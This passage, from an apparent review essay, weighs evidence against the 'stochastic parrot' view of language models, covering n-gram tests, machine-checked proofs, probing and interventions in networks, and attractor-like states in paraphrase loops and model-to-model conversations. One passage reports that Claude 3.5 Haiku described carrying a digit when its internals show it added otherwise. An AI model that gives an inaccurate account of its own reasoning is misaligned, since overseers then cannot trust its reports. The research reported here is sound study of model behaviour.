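They gave the table 12 versions of the two translation prompts and checked eight collections of training text. A collection's most likely next token belonged to the correct answer in only one case, a shortened version of the digit prompt, and it was not the answer's first token. They also gave the table most of the answer. After "354075608095!-34086070", the key continues with "95#-". The longest ending of that string that the table could find was "34086070", and its best guess for the next character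 was 3 in one collection and 0 in another.

A search for 19 telling phrases from the prompts and answers also found nothing relevant. Only one phrase, a paraphrase about zero as a space symbol, turned up, in a manual for embroidery software and a forum question about email links.

This rules out the n-gram table as an explanation for the digit answers and makes plain copying very unlikely. It is less conclusive about Qwen's training data, because Qwen passed the digit task after training on 36 trillion tokens that nobody outside Alibaba can search. OLMo's developers publish its training data, but OLMo failed the task. The researchers also mention that ChatGPT appeared to recall part of one of their rules weeks after a pilot session, though they consider a leak into the tested models very unlikely.

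An n-gram table could still match a model's predictions on much ordinary text, because many words are easy to predict from the few before them. After "thanks for your", for example, a table and a chatbot may well agree. Frequent agreement on everyday prose would therefore be compatible with the digit results. Their predictions differ where the recent words are a poor guide to the next one, and those cases may be a small fraction of all text.

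### New proofs that a computer has checked

In 2026 AI systems solved open mathematical problems, and computers checked many of the proofs. Kontorovich (2025), a number theorist, explains in *The Shape of Math To Come* why such checking matters. He wrote the paper in September 2025, before these results.

A poem survives one badly chosen word, but a single false step can ruin a proof. Kontorovich supposes that a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and that a proof takes 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole proof is right is

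0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004 percent

Lean, the most widely discussed proof-checking program, goes line by line through a proof written in a formal language. It accepts a line only if it follows logically from the axioms and what has already been proved, regardless of how plausible the line sounds. Kontorovich quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who is reluctant to read machine-written proofs closely because whatever produced them believed only that the text was "plausible", whereas a human author would have believed it was true.

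Checking a model's proofs in Lean rules out one explanation that the stochastic parrot view offers for its success. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that readers supply the coherence they find in a model's text because they imagine a mind behind it. That is a serious possibility for a poem or a consoling message, but it can't explain why a proof is correct, because Lean checks each step by fixed rules.

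A proof of an open problem also cannot be a copy of an earlier proof, although it may well include known lemmas. Bender's reply that chance alone produces new sequences does little to explain a long argument in which almost any change would introduce an error.

But the proof may not be due to the language model alone. Suppose the program proposes one step at a time, Lean rejects the bad ones, and the program tries again. At 99 percent accuracy, it would need about 1000 / 0.99 ≈ 1,010 attempts to complete the 1,000 steps. Without Lean's checks, it would almost certainly make at least one error along the way.

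Checking cannot replace good proposals, however. If a step consists of 20 symbols and there are 50 to choose from, there are 50^20, or about 10^34, candidates, far too many to try blindly. And Lean will accept any valid step, including one that leads nowhere, so the proposer has to find steps that get closer to the theorem. Nor is a checker always necessary. Kontorovich reports that several AI systems claimed gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that roughly half of them worked purely in ordinary language. (Google DeepMind's was a partial exception, because it called on a separate program for geometry.)

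Together, the new proofs refute the idea that these systems can only repeat stored text, and they are strong evidence against the strong hypothesis. They are weak evidence against Bender and Koller's 2020 argument, for two reasons. First, developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, often using a checker's verdict as the reward, which closely resembles the unit tests that Bender and Koller accepted as a source of partial grounding. Second, Lean compares symbols with symbols, so a person still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what mathematicians meant. Kontorovich makes this confirmation a condition for relying on the result.

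### How much a novel rule excludes

If a model follows a new rule, that excludes some statistical explanations but not others. A table of stored sequences could not have produced the digit translation. Neither could a system that favours whatever is already in the prompt, because the prompt contains no digits.

A learned procedure could follow such an instruction. Web text contains many glossaries, codes, grammar lessons and puzzles in which one passage says what a symbol stands for and a later passage uses it that way. A network that gets better at predicting such text might acquire a general routine of writing B in place of A whenever the prompt gives B as the symbol for A. This routine comes from statistics and can be called a pattern, but any symbols can fill the roles of A and B, including ones that have never occurred together.

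Whether such a routine counts as a surface pattern depends partly on how the term is defined. A defender of the strong hypothesis could try to include it among the "similar symbolic patterns" in Zimmerman and colleagues' definition. But the hypothesis would then allow models to learn general procedures from text and apply them to new material on request, which is most of what its critics wanted to establish. Zimmerman and colleagues themselves think that the models acquired their abstractions through statistical learning.

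The word "meaning" should also be used cautiously here, because a short program could translate the two sentences by replacing "cat" with 8 and "father" with 7, and nobody would say that it knew what a cat was. But such a program cannot read the instructions, so a programmer has to turn them into code, whereas Qwen went from a paragraph of English to the right operations by itself.

Following the instruction in these tests means getting from an expression to what its author wanted, which is how Bender and Koller define understanding. It is also the easiest case for a system that handles only text, because the author wanted more text.

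Qwen's behaviour also leaves open whether it represents possession as something that "her" and "mother's" have in common or looks up each word separately and assembles the results. Both methods would produce the same 26 characters, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

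## What has been found inside the networks

Researchers study a network's hidden states, the vectors inside it, to find out how it reaches an answer. They can read a property from those vectors, or change them and watch the output.

### Reading a state and changing it

Reading takes a probe, which researchers train on hidden states paired with the correct value of some property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

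softmax(Wx + b)

where x is the hidden state, and W and b are numbers that the probe's own training sets. Each possible value of the property gets a weighted sum of the entries of x as its score. If the probe does well on new inputs, the hidden states carry information about the property.

Even when a probe recovers information from a network's hidden states, the network may not use that information, and the probe may have computed it itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a network that processes a list of moves in a board game. Its hidden states might record only the moves, while the probe learns the rules during its own training and uses them to compute the position from the moves.

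What a probe can compute depends on its design. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the property is whether they differ. A linear probe with weights w and v gives the differing states (0, 1) and (1, 0) scores of v and w, and the matching states (0, 0) and (1, 1) scores of 0 and w + v. Each pair of scores adds up to w + v, so no cut-off can have both differing states above it and both matching states below. A linear probe therefore fails, but a probe with one extra layer can compare the numbers itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the network has made the comparison.

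An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher keeps the input text the same, changes a hidden state so that it encodes a different value, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes to match the new value. A probe can detect information that plays no part in producing the output, but changing that information would have no effect on the output.

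### A board recovered from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods to test whether a network trained on sequences just memorizes surface statistics or represents the process that generates them. They trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

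The training data were 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written as lists such as "F5 D6 C3". Each of the 60 squares where players can move had its own token. Nothing in the data stated that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. Training reduced the share of the network's top predictions that were illegal moves from 93 percent to 0.01 percent. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent on games it had never seen, so memorization can't explain its accuracy.

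They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47 percent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on a network with random weights. A probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the network's best layer, compared with 26 percent on the random network. Training had therefore made the board much easier to recover from the hidden states.

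Changing one disc can change which moves are legal. In a row with a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap along that row. For the intervention, Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden state until the probe's output for one disc changed, and did the same in each later layer. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing moves and illegal ones as errors.

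Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The list of moves was the same before and after each edit, but the output followed the edited board. Memorized positions can't explain this, because the impossible boards never occurred in training.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) and found that linear probes do work if they read whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and combining these is the same problem as comparing the two numbers above. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even when a linear probe for ownership succeeds.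 This makes it less likely that the earlier probes had computed the board position themselves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the test to seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board features. The result therefore isn't limited to one small network, but it still depends on a convenient domain. A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, whereas a news story leaves most of the world unstated.

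### Words chosen in advance

A commercial chatbot is much harder to study because nobody knows beforehand which properties to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable approximation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million "features", many of which activate for a recognizable concept. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their explanations by changing the same features in the real model.

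In one test, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Tracing showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step, although the prompt never named it, and had not relied only on memorizing "Austin" as a word that often appears near "Dallas" and "capital".

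In another prompt, the researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model ended the line in "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the second line ended in the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

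These examples were chosen from the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to a model's hidden states while it processed a new first line. A model that had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" then favoured "sun and rain" for the end of the line.

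Changing the last word doesn't establish planning by itself, because a model could improvise the line and use the altered rhyme only when it reached the end. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the final rhyme, and had the models complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had been leading up to it. In a simpler test with questions, steering a model from the answer "eye" toward "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

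*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes with interventions on the same task. In the largest models of three families, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the next word. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden states at one position with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took on the new rhyme when they did this in every layer.

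| Model | States replaced at the last word of the first line | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui tested 14 models, and only the largest Gemma used the information at the line break. The others relied on the rhyming word itself, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the break. If Ma and Rui had used only probes, they would have concluded that several models store a plan there. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67 percent and 2 percent is far too large for the small number to matter much.

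### Unspoken steps in newer models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's successor to the Haiku work. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which change to a hidden state would make the model more likely, on average over 1,000 prompts, to produce that token now or later. Each token, such as "spider" or "ant", therefore has its own direction. Researchers can use these directions to list the concepts in a hidden state that the model is ready to put into words, or to swap one concept for another without changing the rest of the state.

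Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. Inside the network, the direction for "spider" was active, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

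The researchers also exchanged the answers directly, to check whether exchanging the animals had worked only because the ant direction contained a trace of "6". Exchanging the animals worked only when done earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by about 17 percent of the network's depth. This fits a model that identifies the animal first and then determines how many legs it has.

They also split a more conventional representation of each intermediate concept into the part along these directions and the rest. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61 percent of cases. Exchanging the rest changed the answer in 28 percent of cases, and in 6 percent when the researchers held the first part fixed. Most of what a probe could read about the concept therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

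Other tasks hardly used these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and a task, and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed the wording of the task. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position over a wide range of layers, performance on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on judging the sentiment of a text and finding answers in a passage barely changed. A model can therefore produce much competent text without the unspoken steps that make the spider example impressive, so fluent text is poor evidence that such steps took place.

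The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic's staff ran the experiments on the company's own models, though the work had some outside scrutiny before publication. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that it changed partly in response to their questions.

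### Orbits without gravity

A network can make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the history of astronomy. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to problems that Kepler's geometry couldn't address.

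They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A planet's mass barely affects its own path, so the path alone doesn't reveal the force. The researchers therefore included two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. From there the distances are enough, since a planet twice as far from its sun feels a quarter of the force.

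The network's predictions still didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. A program that searches for formulas to fit a set of numbers analysed these predictions and found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the program analysed the predictions of a simple model that received the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

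Vafa and colleagues used a broader test, which they call an inductive bias probe, on Othello and on a simpler puzzle in which a walker moves along a line of five positions. They retrain a network on a small, made-up task and look at how it generalizes, without reading its hidden states. If the walker starts at position 1, "right, left" and "stay, stay" both leave it there, so a network that keeps track of position should apply what it learns about one sequence to the other. It should also be able to give different answers for different positions.

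A transformer trained on millions of Othello games did no better on either of two measures than one that started from random weights and learned only the small tasks. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the second scored 0.71 and 0.84.

In their mistakes, the networks tended to treat different boards as equivalent when those boards allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers trained one kind of network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves, so it had kept enough of the board to do its original task.

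This result is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT, which tested whether the network uses a representation of the board for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network will use the board for a new task after a little retraining. Their test is stricter and changes the weights, so a network could have a usable representation of the board and still learn the new task some other way. But people expect a model of the world to help with new problems, and these networks did badly by that standard.

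The orbit result is also narrower than it may seem. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse, which a network can continue without calculating a force. Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a nonsensical law, but two isolated bodies also move in ellipses. The network may have learned something closer to Kepler's geometry, which would already be more than surface statistics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why gravity failed to emerge and argues that a transformer's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies toward some solutions over others, influence which model of the world it learns.

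### Many local rules

Vafa and colleagues think their networks rely on rules of thumb that work for one task and fail on others. They cite two 2024 studies of network internals, one about Othello and one about arithmetic, that reached similar conclusions. Both describe a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that together give the right answer most of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one pathway that estimates the sum as near 92 and another that works out its last digit. The second includes a feature that acts like an entry in a memorized table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the pathways give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the 1.

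A local rule can be more than a surface pattern, though. The same table entry was active when the model was about to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. The citation contains neither a plus sign nor the number 1959, so the model had to supply that number and treat the problem as addition. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The rule is narrow, but it is fairly abstract because it applies to quantities missing from the text.

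The edits to impossible Othello boards don't rule out a collection of local rules either. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines that run through one square, so a network could check each line with its own small rule and do just as well on a board that was not in its training data. The edits show that the rules operate on the contents of the squares, but not that the network has a single general rule for all the lines.

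### A model of a domain and a system in motion

The successful interventions are evidence against the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis because they change the output while the input text, with all its surface patterns, stays the same. Predicting the new output requires knowing which board, state or animal the edited hidden state encodes. A collection of local rules would count equally against the hypothesis if the rules operate on such variables. The orbit experiments are a reason not to assume that a network has the right variables just because it predicts well.

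An internal board is a record of the game so far, and it doesn't pull the game toward any particular position. Li and colleagues did see something that resembles a return after a disturbance. When they changed a disc in one layer, the next layer changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit. But the list of moves was still in the context, and later layers could work out the correct colour from it again, so the recovery isn't evidence of an attractor.

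Showing that a model has dynamics requires tracking a quantity from one token to the next. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, tracked one in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They took the average hidden state in the most repetitive quarter of their runs, subtracted the average in the least repetitive quarter, and measured how far each new state lay along the resulting direction. Averaged over a run, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.93 with repetition in 140 new runs, and 0.57 after they removed differences due to temperature. Its previous value also helped predict its next one. When they pushed the hidden states in the same direction, repetition generally increased.

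Johnson and colleagues conclude that such models are not stochastic parrots. Their measurement is relevant to whether text generation follows regular dynamics, but it doesn't show that the model represents anything beyond how repetitive its text is, and even the Sam table can get stuck in a loop. The researchers also applied the push at every token, so the experiment can't show whether a run would return to its earlier behaviour after the push stopped.

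## Whether models left running settle into states of their own

To test for an attractor, a researcher first finds a state that runs regularly reach, then disturbs a run in that state and sees whether it returns without further intervention. Repeated paraphrasing is the simplest place to look for such a state, because the task stays the same at every step and only the wording changes.

### Paraphrases that alternate

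Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They started from 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. In each round the model wrote ten candidates at temperature 0.6, and the program kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. That candidate then replaced the previous text in the next prompt.

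The runs soon alternated between two paraphrases, although a sentence has a vast number of possible ones. In a GPT-4o-mini run about the filibuster in the US Senate, rounds 7 and 9 are identical except for one word added in round 9. They begin "In this way" and use the word "safeguard" for the filibuster, while round 8 begins "In this manner" and uses "protection".

Wang and colleagues measured this with the edit distance d between two texts, which is based on how many characters have to change to turn one into the other. It is 0 for identical texts and at most 1. If T_i is the text after round i and M is the number of rounds, their periodicity score is

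τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) × Σ d(T_i, T_(i−2)), summed from i = 3 to M

A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and the smallest Qwen2.5 model 0.86. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of rounds. The odd rounds resembled one another and so did the even rounds, which is consistent with a two-step cycle.

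A loop that always produces the same output from the same text must eventually repeat itself if the number of possible texts is finite. These runs came close to repeating themselves within 15 rounds. Without a bias toward particular wordings, repetition would usually take far longer. If each of a million paraphrases led to another one picked at random, a run would need about √(π × 1,000,000 / 2) ≈ 1,250 rounds to return to a text it had already produced.

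Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, in which the models favour certain wordings and each round strengthens the preference. Their evidence is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so 1 means no uncertainty. The perplexity of each new paraphrase fell over the rounds. The perplexity of the reverse step, from a paraphrase to its source, started much higher and fell to about the same level. By then the ten candidates were also very similar.

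The cycle has two steps because the instruction asks for new wording, so the model can't keep repeating the same text. If B is the most likely rewording of A, and A is the most likely rewording of B, the run alternates between them. Other reversible tasks had the same effect, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87 for polishing a text, clarifying it, making it more formal, and translating it back and forth. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. This suggests that the models' own preference for a few wordings underlies the cycle, whose length is set by the instruction.

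More than one model shows that preference. The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they switched among four models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Raising the temperature made the texts differ more, but the alternation ended only when the output became nonsense. A prompt that demanded varied grammar weakened the cycle, lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Keeping a random candidate instead of the most likely one also weakened it, so the cycle's strength depends partly on the program's selection rule.

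Wang and colleagues came closest to testing a disturbance when they edited 5 percent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. They conclude that the cycle exerts a strong pull. But the score compares each text only with the one two rounds earlier. If the model kept every edit and otherwise alternated perfectly, those two texts would differ by only about a tenth, so the score can't show whether a run returns to its original pair of wordings or moves to a neighbouring pair. Comparing later rounds with the pair from before the first edit would show which happened.

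### Copies of Claude in conversation

Conversations have no fixed task to keep them on one subject, so it would be more surprising if they ended alike. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model in May 2025, describes connecting two copies of the model and giving them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or stretches of blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

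In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave the model a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one, instead of inviting free conversation. One of these interactions began with plans for a criminal network and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." About 13 percent of the interactions in these tests reached the state within 50 turns.

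In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview about their experiments at Anthropic, Bowman and Fish describe bliss as the default outcome for Opus 4 unless a prompt steers the conversation elsewhere. Bowman wrote prompts meant to reproduce the dark prophecies that some people had obtained by connecting copies of Claude. He got almost none, but the bliss kept appearing. These runs are better evidence of a broad basin than the 200 friendly openings, because their prompts aimed at a different outcome.

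The usual explanation is feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that training made Claude "kind of a hippie" in character, and that small biases accumulate when the model responds to its own output. Bowman thinks this is about right. But accumulation alone doesn't explain why a conversation settles. If each reply were 10 percent warmer than the last, warmth would grow 17-fold over 30 replies and keep growing. The interviewer Clara Collier pointed out that, on this theory, the conversations should become ever more manic, but they eventually calm into near-silence. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct stages that simple extrapolation would not predict. Bowman added that successive Claude models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to reveal the cause.

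Later models end up in different states. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each for several models, using various phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common subject | A typical ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, in 32% of conversations |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | An exchange of single emoji, in 57% |
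| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation, in 55% |

Spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, and was 37 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it's unclear whether such differences amount to personalities or only to trained habits of style. Neither Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 nor its September card for Fable 5.1 lists a section on conversations between copies of the model.

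The set-up partly causes these endings, because the program keeps requesting replies even when nothing is left to say. When two copies of Mythos Preview discuss being unable to conclude, they are describing their situation accurately. In the 2025 experiments, when Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had typically not reached the bliss, emoji or silence. The early stages therefore appear whether or not the models can end the conversation, while the famous final stage depends on their being unable to end it.

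### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave single models tools and instructions saying that they had "no external task" and could do what they wanted. Szeider also told each model that it existed in cycles, and that its last response in one cycle would be a private note to itself in the next. The model could save and retrieve notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Six models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, completed three runs of ten cycles each.

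Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Producing something | All three of GPT-5's, all three of o3's and one of Grok 4's | o3 designed an algorithm inspired by ant trails and found four bugs in its own code |
| Experimenting on itself | Two of Claude Sonnet 4's, one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and one of Grok 4's | Gemini predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong |
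| Philosophizing about itself | All three of Claude Opus 4.1's, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, one of Claude Sonnet 4's and one of Grok 4's | Opus compared its identity to a jazz improvisation |

Three of the six models each showed a single pattern across all three runs. If patterns occurred at random regardless of the model, in the proportions 7, 4 and 7 out of 18, a given model's three runs would all match about 13 percent of the time. The chance of this happening for at least three of the six models would be only about 3 percent. The model therefore probably affects the pattern, but with only three runs per model the evidence is weak.

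These tendencies also come from a single set of instructions, and telling a model that it exists in cycles encourages it to write about its existence. Szeider ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which leaves little variation between repeated runs. The operator had some influence too. When Opus asked about the "win condition" of their interaction, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the model then took finitude as its theme. A project can also last ten cycles without the model having any tendency to settle into it, because the loop carries the plan forward in the model's messages and notes.

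Szeider argues that the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text, not from self-awareness. The patterns are repeatable, but the experiment didn't vary the starting points or disturb the runs, so it can't show that they are attractors.

### Debates on twenty topics

Varying the topic is a more demanding test, because a theme that comes only from the opening should change when the topic does. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Each debate started from a neutral statement, and the instructions gave one participant reasons to support a position and the other reasons to oppose it. The participants were either copies of one model (self-play) or different models (mixed play), such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini.

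Ko and Geiping used an embedding model to turn each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. To remove differences due to topic, they subtracted the average vector of all the replies on the same topic. The remainder reflected the model, its role and the course of the conversation. For each model's self-play debates, averaging the final reply vectors of the two roles gives one endpoint per topic, and these endpoints form a cloud.

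On a two-dimensional map, the models' paths began close together and moved into different regions over the 20 turns. To measure how far apart these regions were, Ko and Geiping divided the distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own:

S(A) = min d²(A, B) / W(A), taking the smallest value over all other models B

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour. The scores were 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.39 for Qwen 3.5, 2.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.05 for GPT-4o mini, 1.84 for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.81 for GPT-4.1 nano, 1.55 for Grok 4.1 and 1.50 for Nemotron 3 Nano. Opus took part only in 10-turn debates, to save money.

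The formula doesn't support that threshold, because no set of endpoints can score below 1. The average squared distance between two clouds always includes the spread of both:

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + g²

where g is the distance between their centres. Dividing by W(A) gives

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + g²) / W(A)

Suppose two models each have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line, so W is 1 for both. The four squared distances between one model's endpoints and the other's are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Each model therefore scores 2, even though their clouds are identical. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2.

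A low score doesn't prove overlap either, because in 384 dimensions two clouds can be widely spread in most directions and still be cleanly separated in one. A high score can come from a compact cloud in the middle of a looser one, even though the two overlap. A better test would shuffle the model names among the endpoints many times and check how often the shuffled data scored as high as the real data. Another would train a classifier to recognize the models on 19 topics and test it on the twentieth.

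Two of Ko and Geiping's other checks are more informative. When both participants were neutral "discussants" with no side to defend, the paths still separated by model, so the debating roles alone don't explain the regions. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, each model's runs ended in comparable regions. A second embedding method gave similar results.

### House style as a rival explanation

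A model with a fixed style could produce the same regions without moving toward them during the conversation. For example, a model might always compliment its partner, write three short paragraphs and finish with a question. Each of its reply vectors would combine a part for the topic, a constant part for the style and some random variation. Subtracting the topic's average would leave the style, so the endpoints would form a separate cloud on every topic, with any seed and in either role. The score uses only the last replies, so it would be just as high as for a model that arrived there gradually.

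The best evidence against this explanation is that the paths start close together, since a constant style should separate the models from the first reply onward. However, the first replies all respond to the same opening statement, and every model's instructions give the same kinds of reasons for each side. As the debaters use up this shared material, style may account for more of what they write, so a constant style could also look like gradual movement.

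An experiment could separate the effect of a model's style from that of the conversation by giving every model the same 19 replies, written by other models, and asking only for the twentieth. If that reply is already in the model's own region, style is enough to explain the result, but if the model takes several turns to get there, the conversation also contributes.

The regions correspond to recognizable behaviour. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate each turn for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most, while Nemotron was forceful but nearly always agreed. Anthropic independently reported in its April 2026 card that Haiku 4.5 was unusual in making the conversation itself the main subject, which it did in half of its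 free conversations. The tendency appeared in both debates and open-ended chats, under different instructions and scoring methods, so it doesn't depend on the topic or on one laboratory's set-up.

Models without assigned roles also settled at different average opinions on a five-point scale. Grok stayed on the supportive side and Claude Haiku slightly below the midpoint. The models did not become steadily more extreme, which one would expect if every small bias kept growing. Ko and Geiping also cite a LessWrong post by Bricknell, which found that DeepSeek-V3's conversations end in distinct clusters and that the starting conversation predicts which one. One model's conversations can therefore have several common endings.

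### Unequal pull between models

Mixed debates show what happens when two tendencies meet. Ko and Geiping measured how far model A's endpoint moved toward model B's:

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

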